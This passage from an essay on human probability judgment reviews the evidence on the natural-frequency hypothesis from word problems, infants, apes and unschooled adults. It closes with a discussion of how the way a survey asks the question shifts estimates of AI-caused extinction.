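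Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, judge the ecological rationality account better but also criticize researchers for dividing into camps. McDowell and Jacobs go further, arguing that once the claims about evolution and dual processes are set aside, both accounts give the same explanation, which is that natural frequencies show the structure of a problem in a way that simplifies the calculation. That explanation leaves out the evolved mechanism, Cosmides and Tooby's most distinctive claim.

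### How large the benefit is

The meta-analysis covers 35 papers published by the end of 2015, with 9,611 participants. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that in the simplest kind of study, where people without special expertise are given one problem and no picture, an average of 24% solve it with natural frequencies and 4% with conditional probabilities. Both figures are far below Cosmides and Tooby's from 1996. The table compares them, using the clearly worded percentage version from Cosmides and Tooby's fifth experiment.

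| Study | Correct with counts | Correct with percentages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby, counts only | 76% | 36% | 5.6 |
| Cosmides and Tooby, students draw the cases | 92% | not tested | – |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, full version | 46% | 16% | 4.5 |
| McDowell and Jacobs, average for a simple study | 24% | 4% | 7.1 |

The odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure in the two formats. At Stanford, a 76% success rate with counts meant about 3.2 successes for every failure, while 36% with percentages meant about 0.56, so the ratio was 5.6. By this measure, the benefit of counts at Stanford was unremarkable. The Stanford students stood out because they did well in both formats once the wording was clear.

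Several things probably raised their scores. Students could take the shortcut of dividing 1 by 50, and the scoring accepted the result. They were told that the test caught every case, so they did not have to work out how many sick people would test positive. They may also have been unusually good with numbers. In a separate analysis of the studies that measured numerical skill, McDowell and Jacobs estimate that skilled participants outscored others by 25 points with natural frequencies and 11 points with probabilities. Payment is a less likely reason, because flat fees made almost no difference across studies.

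The students who reached 92% also had a grid to draw on. The estimated benefit of a picture could account for the extra 16 points, but Cosmides and Tooby found no benefit from a finished picture, only from drawing one. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* describes a similar effect with packs of cards. People who could handle and rearrange the cards reasoned better with single-event probabilities as well as with natural frequencies.

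Working through a problem by hand helps with information in either format. It seems to do more than make people represent individual cases, because the improvement did not come just from having every group laid out in the pack or having separate items to count.

Success rates in individual studies range from almost nothing to 90%, so the average of 24% is not a fixed limit. Its confidence interval runs from 13% to 40%. McDowell and Jacobs allowed for differences such as pictures, expertise and the number of problems, but more than 70% of the variation remained. They also found some signs of selective publication, which in this case may have made their estimates too low.

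Cosmides and Tooby thought the most important question was whether people do worse when asked for one person's chance. In 1996, students given counts did 17 points worse when asked this way. In the meta-analysis, asking for a probability after giving natural frequencies lowered the success rate by only about 2 points. That estimate rests on few studies, and the true effect could be substantial in either direction, so it does not overturn the earlier finding.

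Questions that ask for a frequency can even be harder than questions that ask for a probability. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, when people had to apply information about a sample of one size to a sample of another size, they did better if the question asked for a probability, whichever format the information came in. A probability applies to a group of any size, while a count has to be scaled up or down.

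### Why most people still fail with natural frequencies

Three quarters of people in a typical study still get the wrong answer when a problem uses natural frequencies, which is surprising if this format suits the mind and makes the calculation so short. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined people's written calculations to find out why. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics, one problem in probabilities and one in natural frequencies.

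In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the 99,990 who are not addicted, so 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%, of the people with needle marks are addicted. The other problem is about drunk drivers and car accidents. The students either drew a tree diagram or received one, and the question about natural frequencies asked for a "proportion", so they could answer in either format.

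Given natural frequencies, 49% of the students converted them back into probabilities. Only 18% of those given probabilities converted them into counts. The choice made a large difference in the heroin problem:

| Format of the problem | Format the student used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
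| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

Students who used counts did well whatever they had read, and those who used probabilities did badly. Because the students chose their own method, some of this difference may reflect ability. A student who understands the problem may be more likely to see that counts are easier. Results also varied a great deal between students.

Weber and colleagues explain the conversions by a mental set, the tendency to stick with a familiar method and overlook an easier one. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 water-jar experiments, people who had learned a complicated way to measure out water kept using it when a simple way was available. German schools teach students to solve statistical problems with probabilities, and many textbooks use them even when the problem gives absolute numbers. Some students may also think that counts are not proper mathematics.

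This account is plausible for mathematics students in Germany, but it may not apply to people with less training. It also leaves part of the failure unexplained, since 39% of those who received natural frequencies and used them still got the heroin problem wrong. Across both problems and all methods of calculation, 36% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 20% with probabilities. Nearly all of that benefit came from the heroin problem, as the rates for the problem about drivers were 22% and 19%.

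Each additional step also gives people another chance to make a mistake. McDowell and Jacobs describe research by Ayal and Beyth-Marom in which success with natural frequencies fell from 55% when a problem needed one step to 10% when it needed four. A mechanism that accepted any count and returned the answer should not be so sensitive to the number of steps. Cosmides and Tooby could reply that the mechanism makes only the final comparison, and that the reader has to prepare the numbers for it.

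Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. McDowell and Jacobs do not find a stronger effect in that group. The disagreement depends partly on how the effect is measured. In their separate analysis, natural frequencies raise the success rate from about 4% to 26% among people with low numeracy and from about 15% to 51% among people with high numeracy. The high-numeracy group gains more percentage points, but its odds of success rise about sixfold, compared with about ninefold in the low-numeracy group.

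Natural frequencies therefore help people with weak numerical skills, though most of them still fail. This fits the explanation that counts remove some of the arithmetic and people must do the rest with learned skills. It does not rule out an evolved mechanism for frequencies, because having to read numbers and choose among them could prevent people from using it. To avoid this obstacle, researchers testing for the mechanism have to let people see the events for themselves.

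## Judgments from observed events in adults, infants and animals

Cosmides and Tooby's hypothesis is about events that people witness, so word problems test it only indirectly. In *Individuation, Counting, and Statistical Inference* (1998), Brase, Cosmides and Tooby report that a reviewer asked why scores were not higher if the mind has a well-designed system for frequencies. They thought it "remarkable" that such a system works on paper-and-pencil problems at all.

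Brase and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Beach in which adults solved a diagnosis problem after watching the true and false positives occur one by one, but failed when they saw only how common the disease was and learned the accuracy of the test as a percentage. This is what the hypothesis predicts. But *Basic understanding of posterior probability* (Girotto and Pighin, 2015) cites a 1988 study by Gluck and Bower in which adults went through medical records one patient at a time and still misjudged the link between symptom and disease.

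### Whole objects and arbitrary parts

A person has to see things as separate before counting them. Toddlers count teddy bears but not the bears' ears, though they do count parts that have broken off. Brase and colleagues reasoned that a mechanism for frequencies should therefore work best with whole objects. A forager needs to know how many apples are on a tree, but not how many sides its leaves have.

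In a well-known puzzle, a hat contains three cards: one is black on both sides, one is white on both sides, and one has a side of each color. Someone draws a card, and it lands with a black side up. What is the chance that the other side is black too? Most people say one half, because two cards are still possible. The answer is two thirds, because two of the three black sides belong to the all-black card. To see this, people have to count sides instead of cards.

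Brase and colleagues then wrote problems about candy canes and fish that all had the same answer. In one, a friend tastes the end of a cane that might be peppermint throughout or half peppermint and half lemon, so the reader must count ends. In another, whole peppermint canes come from either a peppermint jar or a mixed jar. In a third, someone has broken all the canes in half, so each end is a separate object. Groups of 21 to 34 students at Santa Barbara each solved one problem.

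| What the reader has to count | Correct, question about one draw | Correct, question about many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Sides of cards | 7% | 28% |
| Ends of candy canes | 3% | 21% |
| Whole candy canes | 24% | 45% |
| Halves of broken canes | 33% | 56% |
| Sides of fish | 7% | 36% |
| Whole fish | 26% | 50% |
| Fish fillets | 19% | 62% |

People scored higher when the problem was about whole objects, and canes broken in half helped as much as whole canes. They may have done well on the fillet problem partly because they read that each all-blue fish yields two blue fillets. The broken-cane problem has no such hint, so it is better evidence.

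However, whole objects helped about as much with questions about a single draw as with questions about many. The result shows that people find some things easier to count than others, but not that the benefit depends on a mechanism for frequencies. A supporter of the nested-sets account could say that breaking the canes makes it easier to see which halves came from which kind of cane. These were also written problems, so they tested how people imagine objects, not how they learn from seeing them.

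### Infants

Babies cannot read a problem or state an answer, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event, assuming that they look longer at what they did not expect. Kayhan, Gredeback and Lindskog (2017) describe experiments with 8-month-olds that Xu and Garcia published in 2008. The babies saw a box that held, for instance, 70 red balls and 5 white ones. An experimenter drew samples from it, some with four red balls and one white, others with four white and one red. The babies looked longer at the mostly white samples, as if they expected a sample to resemble the box.

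In this design, the color that makes up a higher proportion of the balls also has more balls, so a baby could be responding to number instead of proportion. *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2021) reviews a later study in which Denison and Xu separated the two. An experimenter took one lollipop from each of two jars, and 11-month-olds chose between the two lollipops. Their choices followed the proportion of the lollipops they liked in each jar, not the number.

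Téglás, Girotto and colleagues (2007), in *Intuitions of probabilities shape expectations about the future at 12 months*, tested whether infants can judge which outcome is likely without seeing earlier draws. They showed 20 one-year-olds films of four objects bouncing in a container, three of them identical and one different. A screen then hid the container, and one object came out through a pipe. The infants looked for an average of 12.6 seconds when the odd object came out and 9.3 seconds when one of the three identical objects did.

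The odd object might simply have been more interesting, so in a second experiment a bar kept the three identical objects away from the exit. Infants now looked longer (14.3 seconds compared with 12.1) when one of the three came out, which the bar should have made impossible. They seem to have been reacting to how likely each outcome was.

These studies were small and excluded many participants. Téglás and colleagues left another 20 infants out of their first analysis, mostly because they were fussy. *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* reports that other researchers have replicated the basic finding with several methods, but that 12-month-olds have failed some tests involving a single draw. In one study they succeeded when the scene contained only a few objects, but not when it contained more objects in the same ratio. They may have been tracking each object that could come out rather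 than judging a proportion.

### Apes and other animals

In *Apes are intuitive statisticians* (2014), Rakoczy, Clüver and colleagues adapted the lollipop task for 33 chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. Nearly all of the apes consistently preferred banana pellets to carrots. An experimenter showed each ape two transparent buckets of 80 items. One had four banana pellets for every piece of carrot, and the other had the reverse. She took one item from each bucket, hid one in each hand, and let the ape choose a hand.

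The 28 apes in this first experiment chose the hand from the better bucket in 71% of trials. They did equally well on the first trial, before they could have learned from the results. Guessing would have given 50%, and apes found the banana 50% of the time in a control experiment where they could smell the food but not see into the buckets.

The most informative experiment tested whether apes chose by the proportion of banana pellets or by their number. One bucket held 12 banana pellets and 3 pieces of carrot, and the other held 100 pellets and 400 pieces of carrot. The experimenter could not see or feel which item she was offering, so she could not give the ape a hint. Of 26 apes, 20 chose the bucket with the higher proportion of pellets on the first trial, and as a group they chose it in 63% of all trials.

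Rakoczy and colleagues conclude that apes represent relative frequencies. This need not conflict with the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's statement that absolute frequencies are what matter, because the center's formula divides one count by the sum of two. An ape that compared 12 out of 12 + 3 with 100 out of 100 + 400 would choose correctly. The experiment rules out the simpler rule of choosing the bucket with more bananas.

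Monkeys have done less well. In a 2026 study, *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?*, at least one macaque appeared to judge by proportion. Most of the others combined simpler strategies, such as going by the amount of preferred food and switching sides after a disappointing choice. According to the study, there is also some evidence of statistical inference in giraffes and in keas, a species of parrot, but it is too early to say whether these animals inherited the ability from an ancestor they share with primates or evolved it separately.

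### Maya adults without schooling

Laura Fontanari, Vittorio Girotto and colleagues tested people from two Maya groups in Guatemala in 2014. According to *We don't need no education to weigh up chance* (2014), the main group was 20 adults with no formal education. In one task they chose between two containers, one with a higher proportion of winning tokens and the other with more winning tokens overall. In another, described in Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014), they predicted whether two chips drawn at random would be the same color.

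The task closest to Bayes' rule used eight chips. In the version Girotto and Pighin describe, four are red and round, one is red and square, and three are green and square. Before the draw, red is the better bet, by 5 chances to 3. The experimenter then takes a chip without showing it and says it is square. Three of the four square chips are green, so green is now the better bet.

The Maya adults, who had never been to school, revised their bets correctly and did about as well as Italian adults and Maya schoolchildren aged 7 to 9. A basic grasp of chance therefore does not depend on school. The result doesn't show that the ability is innate, because the adults had decades of practice with uncertain events.

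It also doesn't show that they could solve the disease problem. The chips were in plain view, so people only had to look at the square ones and see which color was more common. This resembles the finished diagram in Cosmides and Tooby's 1996 experiments, where the experimenter had already sorted the cases. Choosing a jar with a better mix of sweets requires even less, because there is no new evidence to consider.

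### Described and experienced problems

The psychologist Alison Gopnik asked why adults often seem so bad with probabilities when babies and chimpanzees seem so good. Schulze and Hertwig answer that researchers test the groups differently. Adults usually read a description that summarizes the chances in words and numbers. Babies and apes can't read, so they learn the chances from experience, by watching draws, handling objects or making repeated choices.

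The same difference may explain why psychologists changed their minds about adults. "Man as an Intuitive Statistician", a 1967 research review by Peterson and Beach, found that probability theory described people's judgments fairly well. The main fault researchers saw was that people revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. Within a few years, Kahneman and Tversky had reached a much harsher conclusion.

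Lejarraga and Hertwig compared the methods of more than 600 experiments from both periods. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Hertwig's laboratory reports that participants in the 1960s could usually practice, see samples one item at a time and adjust their answers after feedback. Tversky and Kahneman used written problems instead, and other researchers followed them. Hertwig, Kahneman's opponent in the joint experiments on Linda, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The power of learning from experience* that people's statistical intuitions are "by no means as irrational as has long been suggested".

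This history makes it unsafe to generalize from written problems to human judgment as a whole. But comparing old and new experiments cannot show that the method caused the change, since the questions changed too. *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, a follow-up from 2022, tested the effect of the method directly by comparing description with experience in children and adults, and found that experience helped both groups.

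Scoring also explains part of the contrast between infants and adults. Infants pass if, on average, they look a few seconds longer at the unlikely outcome, and apes pass if they choose correctly more often than chance. Adults fail the disease problem unless they give almost exactly the right number. If researchers asked adults only whether a person with a positive test is more likely to be healthy or ill, the task would be much closer to the apes', though some adults would still get it wrong.

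### How experience misleads

People can count accurately and still be wrong if the cases they see are unrepresentative. Klaus Fiedler and colleagues showed this in 2000 by having people draw records from a file about mammograms and breast cancer to estimate how often a positive test means cancer. People who could search by test result were fairly accurate. Those who had to search by diagnosis drew far too many records of women with cancer and greatly overestimated the figure.

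In the screening problem in Yudkowsky's essay on Bayes' rule, a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Someone who draws 50 records of women with cancer and 50 of healthy women, all given the same test, will see about 40 true positives and 5 false ones, so 89% of the positive tests in that sample belong to women with cancer. The count is correct, but someone who forgets that half the records came from a group that makes up 1% of the population will estimate the chance at 89% instead of 7.8%.

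Cosmides and Tooby could say that people who observe cases as they occur do not select them by diagnosis. This is true of someone walking through a forest, but less true of anyone who learns from stories, since people tend to tell each other about unusual cases. A mechanism that counts cases without adjusting for how they were selected would have made mistakes among hunter-gatherers too.

Judgments from experience can also go wrong when events are rare. Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learned about gambles by sampling the outcomes chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than they should, while people who read a description gave them too much weight. Small samples explain part of this. If an outcome has a 10% chance, the probability of not seeing it in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so many people will choose without having seen it. Cosmides and Tooby's example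 of an inherited fear of snakes allows for such gaps in experience.

*Sample decisions with description and experience* finds that people's choices respond to how much confidence a sample justifies, and suggests that these choices may come closer to the ideal than choices based on exact probabilities.

### Collections seen at once and events seen in sequence

The infants, apes and Maya adults all did well without schooling, and the infants and apes did so without language. This is good evidence against the view that people lack any natural ability to deal with chance, and it makes an evolved ability more plausible. It is much weaker evidence that the ability works on frequencies of past events, because most of these participants had seen no such events and judged what would come out of a collection of objects by looking at it.

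Five-year-olds can bet correctly on the color of a chip when they see what is in the box. When an experimenter makes a series of draws and asks them to predict each one, they use poor strategies, such as naming the color they did not name last time. Girotto and Pighin consider this a serious problem for the frequentist view.

Téglás and colleagues found something similar using films of a ball bouncing inside a box with three holes on one side and one on the other. Children pressed a button when the ball came out, and at first they were faster when it left by the three-hole side. For half of the children, the ball then came out of the single hole in three quarters of the films. The five-year-olds' reactions adapted to this, but the three-year-olds' did not. But when asked afterward, 15 of 23 five-year-olds in this group said the ball had come out more often on the three-hole side.

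These results count against the idea that all judgments of chance begin with remembered frequencies. Cosmides and Tooby made a weaker claim, that at least one mechanism works on frequencies. Their evolutionary argument also allows for judgments based on visible collections. People in the ancestral environment could not see a 25% chance, but they could see a bush on which a quarter of the berries were ripe. By Cosmides and Tooby's own reasoning, selection could have fitted a mechanism to that kind of information as easily as to a record of past hunts.

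Researchers do not agree on what such a mechanism would represent. *理解不确定性* ("Understanding Uncertainty"), a 2026 review of research on children, contrasts theories in which the mind judges numerical proportions with theories in which it reasons logically about what could happen. It is also unclear how specialized the ability is. When infants judge what an experimenter will draw from a box, they ignore balls that are stuck to it, so they combine proportions with knowledge of how objects move. *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* argues that the parrots' ability is also general.

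Animals could help settle the question of format, because researchers can give them the same proportions as a collection or as a series of events. So far the results conflict. *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics* reports that these monkeys failed to predict draws from a collection, while *Long-tailed macaques extract statistical information from repeated types of events* reports that they used repeated events to make good choices, as the frequentist hypothesis would predict. Apes show nearly the opposite pattern. They succeeded with the buckets. But when Eckert et al. (2017) showed them samples and let them choose between the populations the samples came from, they did no better than chance once the number of preferred items no longer indicated the right answer. Eckert and colleagues leave open whether the apes could not make the inference or the task was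 too demanding in other ways.

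## Whether evolved goals can be accepted without adaptive reasoning, and why they were

Whether an evolved sense of chance works on remembered events or on visible collections matters a great deal to the frequentist hypothesis, but not to the claim about evolved goals, since people would crave sugar either way. A reader can therefore believe that people have mechanisms that evolved in an older world while doubting that one of them works on frequencies. It would be harder to accept evolved goals and deny that evolution shaped reasoning at all.

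### What each claim needs

Both of Cosmides and Tooby's claims depend on the same three premises:

- Natural selection builds complex mental mechanisms.
- It fits them to conditions that recurred in the ancestral environment.
- People inherit these mechanisms and run them, whether or not doing so helps them reproduce today.

One can conclude that people do not pursue reproductive fitness by adding only that some of the mechanisms produce motives, and that conditions have changed enough for those motives to lead people away from reproduction. Anyone can check this without an experiment, by noticing that people use contraception and eat sweets they don't need.

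The frequentist hypothesis needs four further premises:

- Judging chance from experience affected our ancestors' reproduction enough for selection to build a mechanism for it, over and above a general ability to learn.
- Information about chance reached them as counts of events.
- The mechanism still needs information in that form and handles percentages and single-event probabilities badly, if at all.
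- Its answers obey at least some of the rules of probability.

Cosmides and Tooby argue for all four, but any of them could be false even if the shared premises are true. Selection might have produced a general learner that picks up counting from experience, as Cannell's theory implies. It might also have produced a mechanism for judging what is in view, or one that stores degrees of confidence. None of these alternatives would change how much people like the taste of chocolate.

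By the conjunction rule, a hypothesis that adds premises to a theory cannot be more probable than the theory alone. Suppose someone is certain of the shared premises and gives each of the four additional premises an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. That person should give the frequentist hypothesis a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With these illustrative figures, a careful reader could be sure about evolved goals and undecided about the frequentist mind.

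Anyone who accepts evolved motives should also expect evolution to have affected how people judge chance, even if they reject particular evolutionary accounts of reasoning. A hunter needed both a desire for meat and some ability to judge where to find it, so selection could hardly have shaped only the desire. This is compatible with the heuristics-and-biases program, since judging by resemblance is quick and often right, and could itself be an adaptation.

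Yudkowsky also thought evolution had shaped human reasoning. In his chapter on biases, he traced people's trust in films to an ancestral environment that had no moving pictures. He left out the frequentist-mind hypothesis, one theory of how evolution shaped judgment, but what he accepted about evolved goals did not require him to include it.

### Errors that the frequentist hypothesis predicts

A mechanism that evolved to work on counts should misfire when a doctor asks for the chance that one patient is ill, just as a taste for sugar misfires in a shop full of chocolate. In 2021, Cosmides and Tooby compared this to a failure of color vision. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset because the visual system corrects for changes in daylight, but it looks brown under sodium streetlights, which give off a kind of light our ancestors never encountered. Cosmides and Tooby think psychologists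 who ask about percentages and single events are likewise testing people's reasoning under conditions it didn't evolve to handle.

The Center for Evolutionary Psychology grants that people seem to be poor at Bayesian reasoning when given such questions, "just as Tversky & Kahneman claim". The frequentist hypothesis predicts the errors at Harvard Medical School, so they are not evidence against it. They are only weak evidence for it, because rival theories predict them too.

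A writer can accept the finding that people badly misjudge the probability of single events without contradicting Cosmides and Tooby. The writer contradicts them only if he or she adds that people reason just as badly about chance in every other form, or that no evolved mechanism handles it correctly.

### The person's goals and the genes' goals

By 2021, Cosmides and Tooby were making a more radical claim about rationality. In 1996 they had used Bayes' rule to decide which answers were correct. Now they argued that nothing entitles logic, probability theory or economics to set the standard for an evolved mind. In their view, nobody can call a choice rational without saying what it is for. Eating charcoal is a bad way to satisfy hunger, but a good idea for someone who has just swallowed poison. Mathematicians and economists developed their tools for purposes such as producing scientific knowledge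 and understanding markets. Cosmides and Tooby considered a mental mechanism rational if its design suits the problem that selection built it to solve, given the information available to hunter-gatherers.

One of their examples comes from foraging research. A bird can feed in either of two patches that average about 200 seeds a day. One yields close to 200 every day, while the other yields anything from 50 to 400. A bird that needs 100 seeds to survive should choose the steady patch, but a bird that needs 300 should gamble on the other. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology reports that people chose the same way in betting tasks with colored balls, preferring the steadier option only when they needed fewer balls than they could expect to draw.

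Cosmides and Tooby use this to explain a famous problem from Tversky and Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One program will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. About 70% of people choose the certain program when they read that it will save 200 people, but about 80% choose the gamble when they read that 400 people will die under the certain program. The two descriptions are equivalent, so economists and psychologists have treated the reversal as irrational. Cosmides and Tooby answer that mentioning deaths raises the minimum number of lives people feel they must save, and that a person with a higher minimum should gamble, like the hungry bird. According to the center, the reversal disappears when researchers state the minimum.

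This may well explain how people choose, but it doesn't fully justify the choice. A health official whose minimum rises because a memo mentions deaths will treat the same outbreak differently depending on how the memo is worded. The official presumably cares about the patients, and the wording changes nothing for them.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West had objected to an earlier form of this view in 2003. They accepted that people's usual answers to the classic problems might reflect good evolutionary design, but denied that this made the answers rational. Genes spread by building bodies that reproduce, but people have their own goals, and a way of thinking that helped genes spread may not help a person achieve them.

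One example comes from Cosmides and Tooby's own research, which describes computer simulations in which agents met strangers and decided whether to cooperate. Some pairs would meet only once, while others would meet again and could benefit from each other many times. An agent usually lost much more by turning away a partner who would have come back than by trusting one who would not. As a result, agents evolved to cooperate 70% to 90% of the time even when they had used Bayes' rule to conclude that a meeting was a one-off. Cosmides and Tooby regard this as the best decision for fitness and so not a bias.

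Suppose people inherited such a disposition, and someone gets a message from a stranger asking for money. The recipient correctly judges that they will never hear from the stranger again, but feels inclined to be generous and pays. The inclination may have served the recipient's ancestors very well, but it has cost the recipient their savings. Stanovich and West's standard depends on what a person wants, so by that standard paying could still be rational if the recipient values generosity for its own sake.

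The claim about evolved goals strengthens this objection. If people wanted above all to maximize their fitness, whatever helped their genes spread would also be good for them. Tooby and Cosmides themselves deny that people want this. A reader who has learned from them that organisms are adaptation-executers therefore has a reason not to judge today's decisions by what once helped reproduction.

Cosmides and Tooby can reply that they are assessing the design of mechanisms, not advising anyone what to do. That defends their claims about mechanisms. But they also say that many supposed fallacies disappear under their standard, and a person who has lost money to a fraud has still made a poor decision.

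Stanovich and West's argument weakens the frequentist hypothesis itself much less, because judging the north canyon accurately was good for both the hunter and the hunter's genes. When accuracy serves both, the two standards agree. Cosmides and Tooby still say that people's answers match the rules of probability when the information is given as counts. A person can accept their account of frequencies and reject the broader theory of rationality that Cosmides and Tooby have since built around it.

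### How much the two camps disagree

In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argue that evolutionary psychologists and heuristics-and-biases researchers do not deeply disagree about how rational people are. The three philosophers think each side has attacked the other's exaggerations. They distinguish these exaggerations from each side's core claims, which it makes when it is being careful and can support with evidence.

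| | Core claims | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics-and-biases researchers | People's judgments of chance break the proper rules on many problems, and heuristics explain many of the errors. | Untrained people have only flawed heuristics to work with. |
| Evolutionary psychologists | People's judgments of chance follow the proper rules on many other problems, and evolved mechanisms explain many of the successes. | The mind's evolved machinery is so good that worries about irrationality are unfounded. |

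The core claims of evolutionary psychologists and of Kahneman and Tversky can all be true together. Evolutionary psychologists claim that counts improve people's performance, and they want to teach doctors to use them. Samuels and colleagues argue that evolutionary psychologists therefore have to accept that people make errors, since answers with nothing wrong with them can't be improved. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that relying on heuristics does not rule out other procedures.

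The two theories also fill gaps in each other. If a mechanism accepts only frequencies, it should produce no answer when it receives a percentage. Yet people do give answers, and most make the same mistake about Linda, so something else in the mind must produce those answers. Samuels and colleagues point out that evolutionary psychologists had offered no detailed theory of what this is, and suggest that it might be the representativeness and availability heuristics. Cosmides and Tooby did explain why people answer 95% to the disease problem, but their explanation doesn't apply to the Linda problem.

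Pinker's work shows that one person can hold both sets of core claims. He accepts the frequentist hypothesis. Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (2021), a review of his book *Rationality*, praises the book's treatment of the heuristics-and-biases literature. The review also says that people can learn what they need to know to think rationally, which someone on either side could accept.

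The reconciliation that Samuels and colleagues propose is still less complete than it sounds, because it depends heavily on the claim that people solve "many" problems correctly. "Many" could mean a tenth of them or nine tenths. For anyone who wants to know how far to trust human judgment, it matters a lot whether stating a problem in counts lets 76% of people solve it or 24%.

Samuels and colleagues also include in their list of core claims that evolved mechanisms explain why people succeed, which is the claim researchers have argued about most. They say that heuristics-and-biases researchers have no reason to object to it. Those researchers need not deny it, but Kahneman and Tversky preferred another explanation, and researchers have kept testing the two against each other.

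The two sides also disagree more than they did in 2002. Samuels and colleagues could say then that both sides judged people's answers by the rules of probability and logic, which was true of the 1996 experiments. In 2021, Cosmides and Tooby denied that those rules are a privileged standard for judging an evolved mind.

Samuels and colleagues accept that some disputes are real, including one about whether single events have probabilities. Gigerenzer had argued that if they do not, people's answers about single events cannot break the rules of probability. Samuels and colleagues reply that people would then be making a different mistake, which is answering a meaningless question with a number. "What is the probability that Linda is a bank teller?" would be as meaningless as the incomplete question "Is Linda taller than?", to which the right response is "Huh?", not "yes". They add that ordinary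 people often talk about the chances of single events, and that if people found such questions meaningless, their answers should be more or less random instead of tending toward the same answer.

This is a good reply to Gigerenzer's defense of human judgment, but it doesn't affect the argument of Cosmides and Tooby, who took no side on what probability means. Samuels and colleagues are right that one can accept both a long list of human errors and the frequentist hypothesis. An author who reports only the errors gives an incomplete account, but isn't thereby arguing against Cosmides and Tooby.

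### Estimating the chance of a single catastrophe

A catastrophe caused by AI would be a single event with no earlier cases on record. Under both accounts of the mind, people's estimates of its probability are suspect, either because people judge by what they can easily imagine or because they have no earlier cases to count.

Restating the problem in counts, the usual remedy, does not help much. A survey could ask in how many of 1,000 worlds like ours AI would wipe out humanity, but nobody has observed the other 999. Real counts raise the difficulty that von Mises's example of Mrs. X illustrates, because different reference classes, such as new technologies, species that encountered a more capable rival, or past predictions of doom, would give very different rates.

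The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found that estimates of extinction risk can depend greatly on how researchers ask for them. It ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting events such as elections and wars) estimated various risks to humanity. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organizers, describes two ways the researchers put the questions to the public.

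In the first survey, people gave percentages. In a follow-up, they saw about ten known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table shows median estimates.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, in percentages | Public, as "1 in X" after examples |
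|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The public's median estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, which would justify enormous spending on prevention. A chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

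Researchers cannot tell which change caused the drop, because the follow-up added the examples as well as the new format. Some people seem to have picked a number from the list. 80,000 Hours reports that when the institute removed the lowest examples in later work, several people chose the new lowest number. They may have had no idea of the right figure, or may have meant only that the risk was as small as a risk can be.

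To separate the explanations, researchers would have to test every combination, as Cosmides and Tooby did with the disease problem. Some people would see the examples and answer in percentages, and others would answer as "1 in X" without seeing any examples.

Even a clean version would not test the frequentist hypothesis, because "a 1-in-30-million chance" contains whole numbers but describes a single event, not a count of things people have observed. It is closer to the "4 chances in 100" that Girotto and Gonzalez used. The result fits Cosmides and Tooby's view that people have no natural scale for the probability of a single event, but it fits anchoring equally well, since people who have just read several tiny probabilities may start from one of them.

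The lower figures are not necessarily better. Karger thinks most people have little feeling for the difference between 1% and one in a million. He gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Examples can also push an estimate up. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of roughly 1 in 50,000.

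Researchers can use death records to check whether examples improve estimates of deaths from stings, but no comparable records exist for human extinction. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. Both groups may be less easily influenced than the public, since experts often arrive with settled opinions and superforecasters have practice with small probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller, a factor of 600, would lower the experts' estimate from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

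Counting can still help, because a forecaster who predicts many single events builds up a track record, as Kahneman and Tversky's surgeon does. On 38 of the tournament's near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Karger had not expected such results to settle much about extinction, because people who disagreed about the long-term danger made similar short-term forecasts.

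Argument did not resolve the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, which left the experts' estimate about eight times as high.

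This shows that a single number from an untrained person is poor evidence of how large the risk is, but not that the risk is small.

### Why the two claims fared differently

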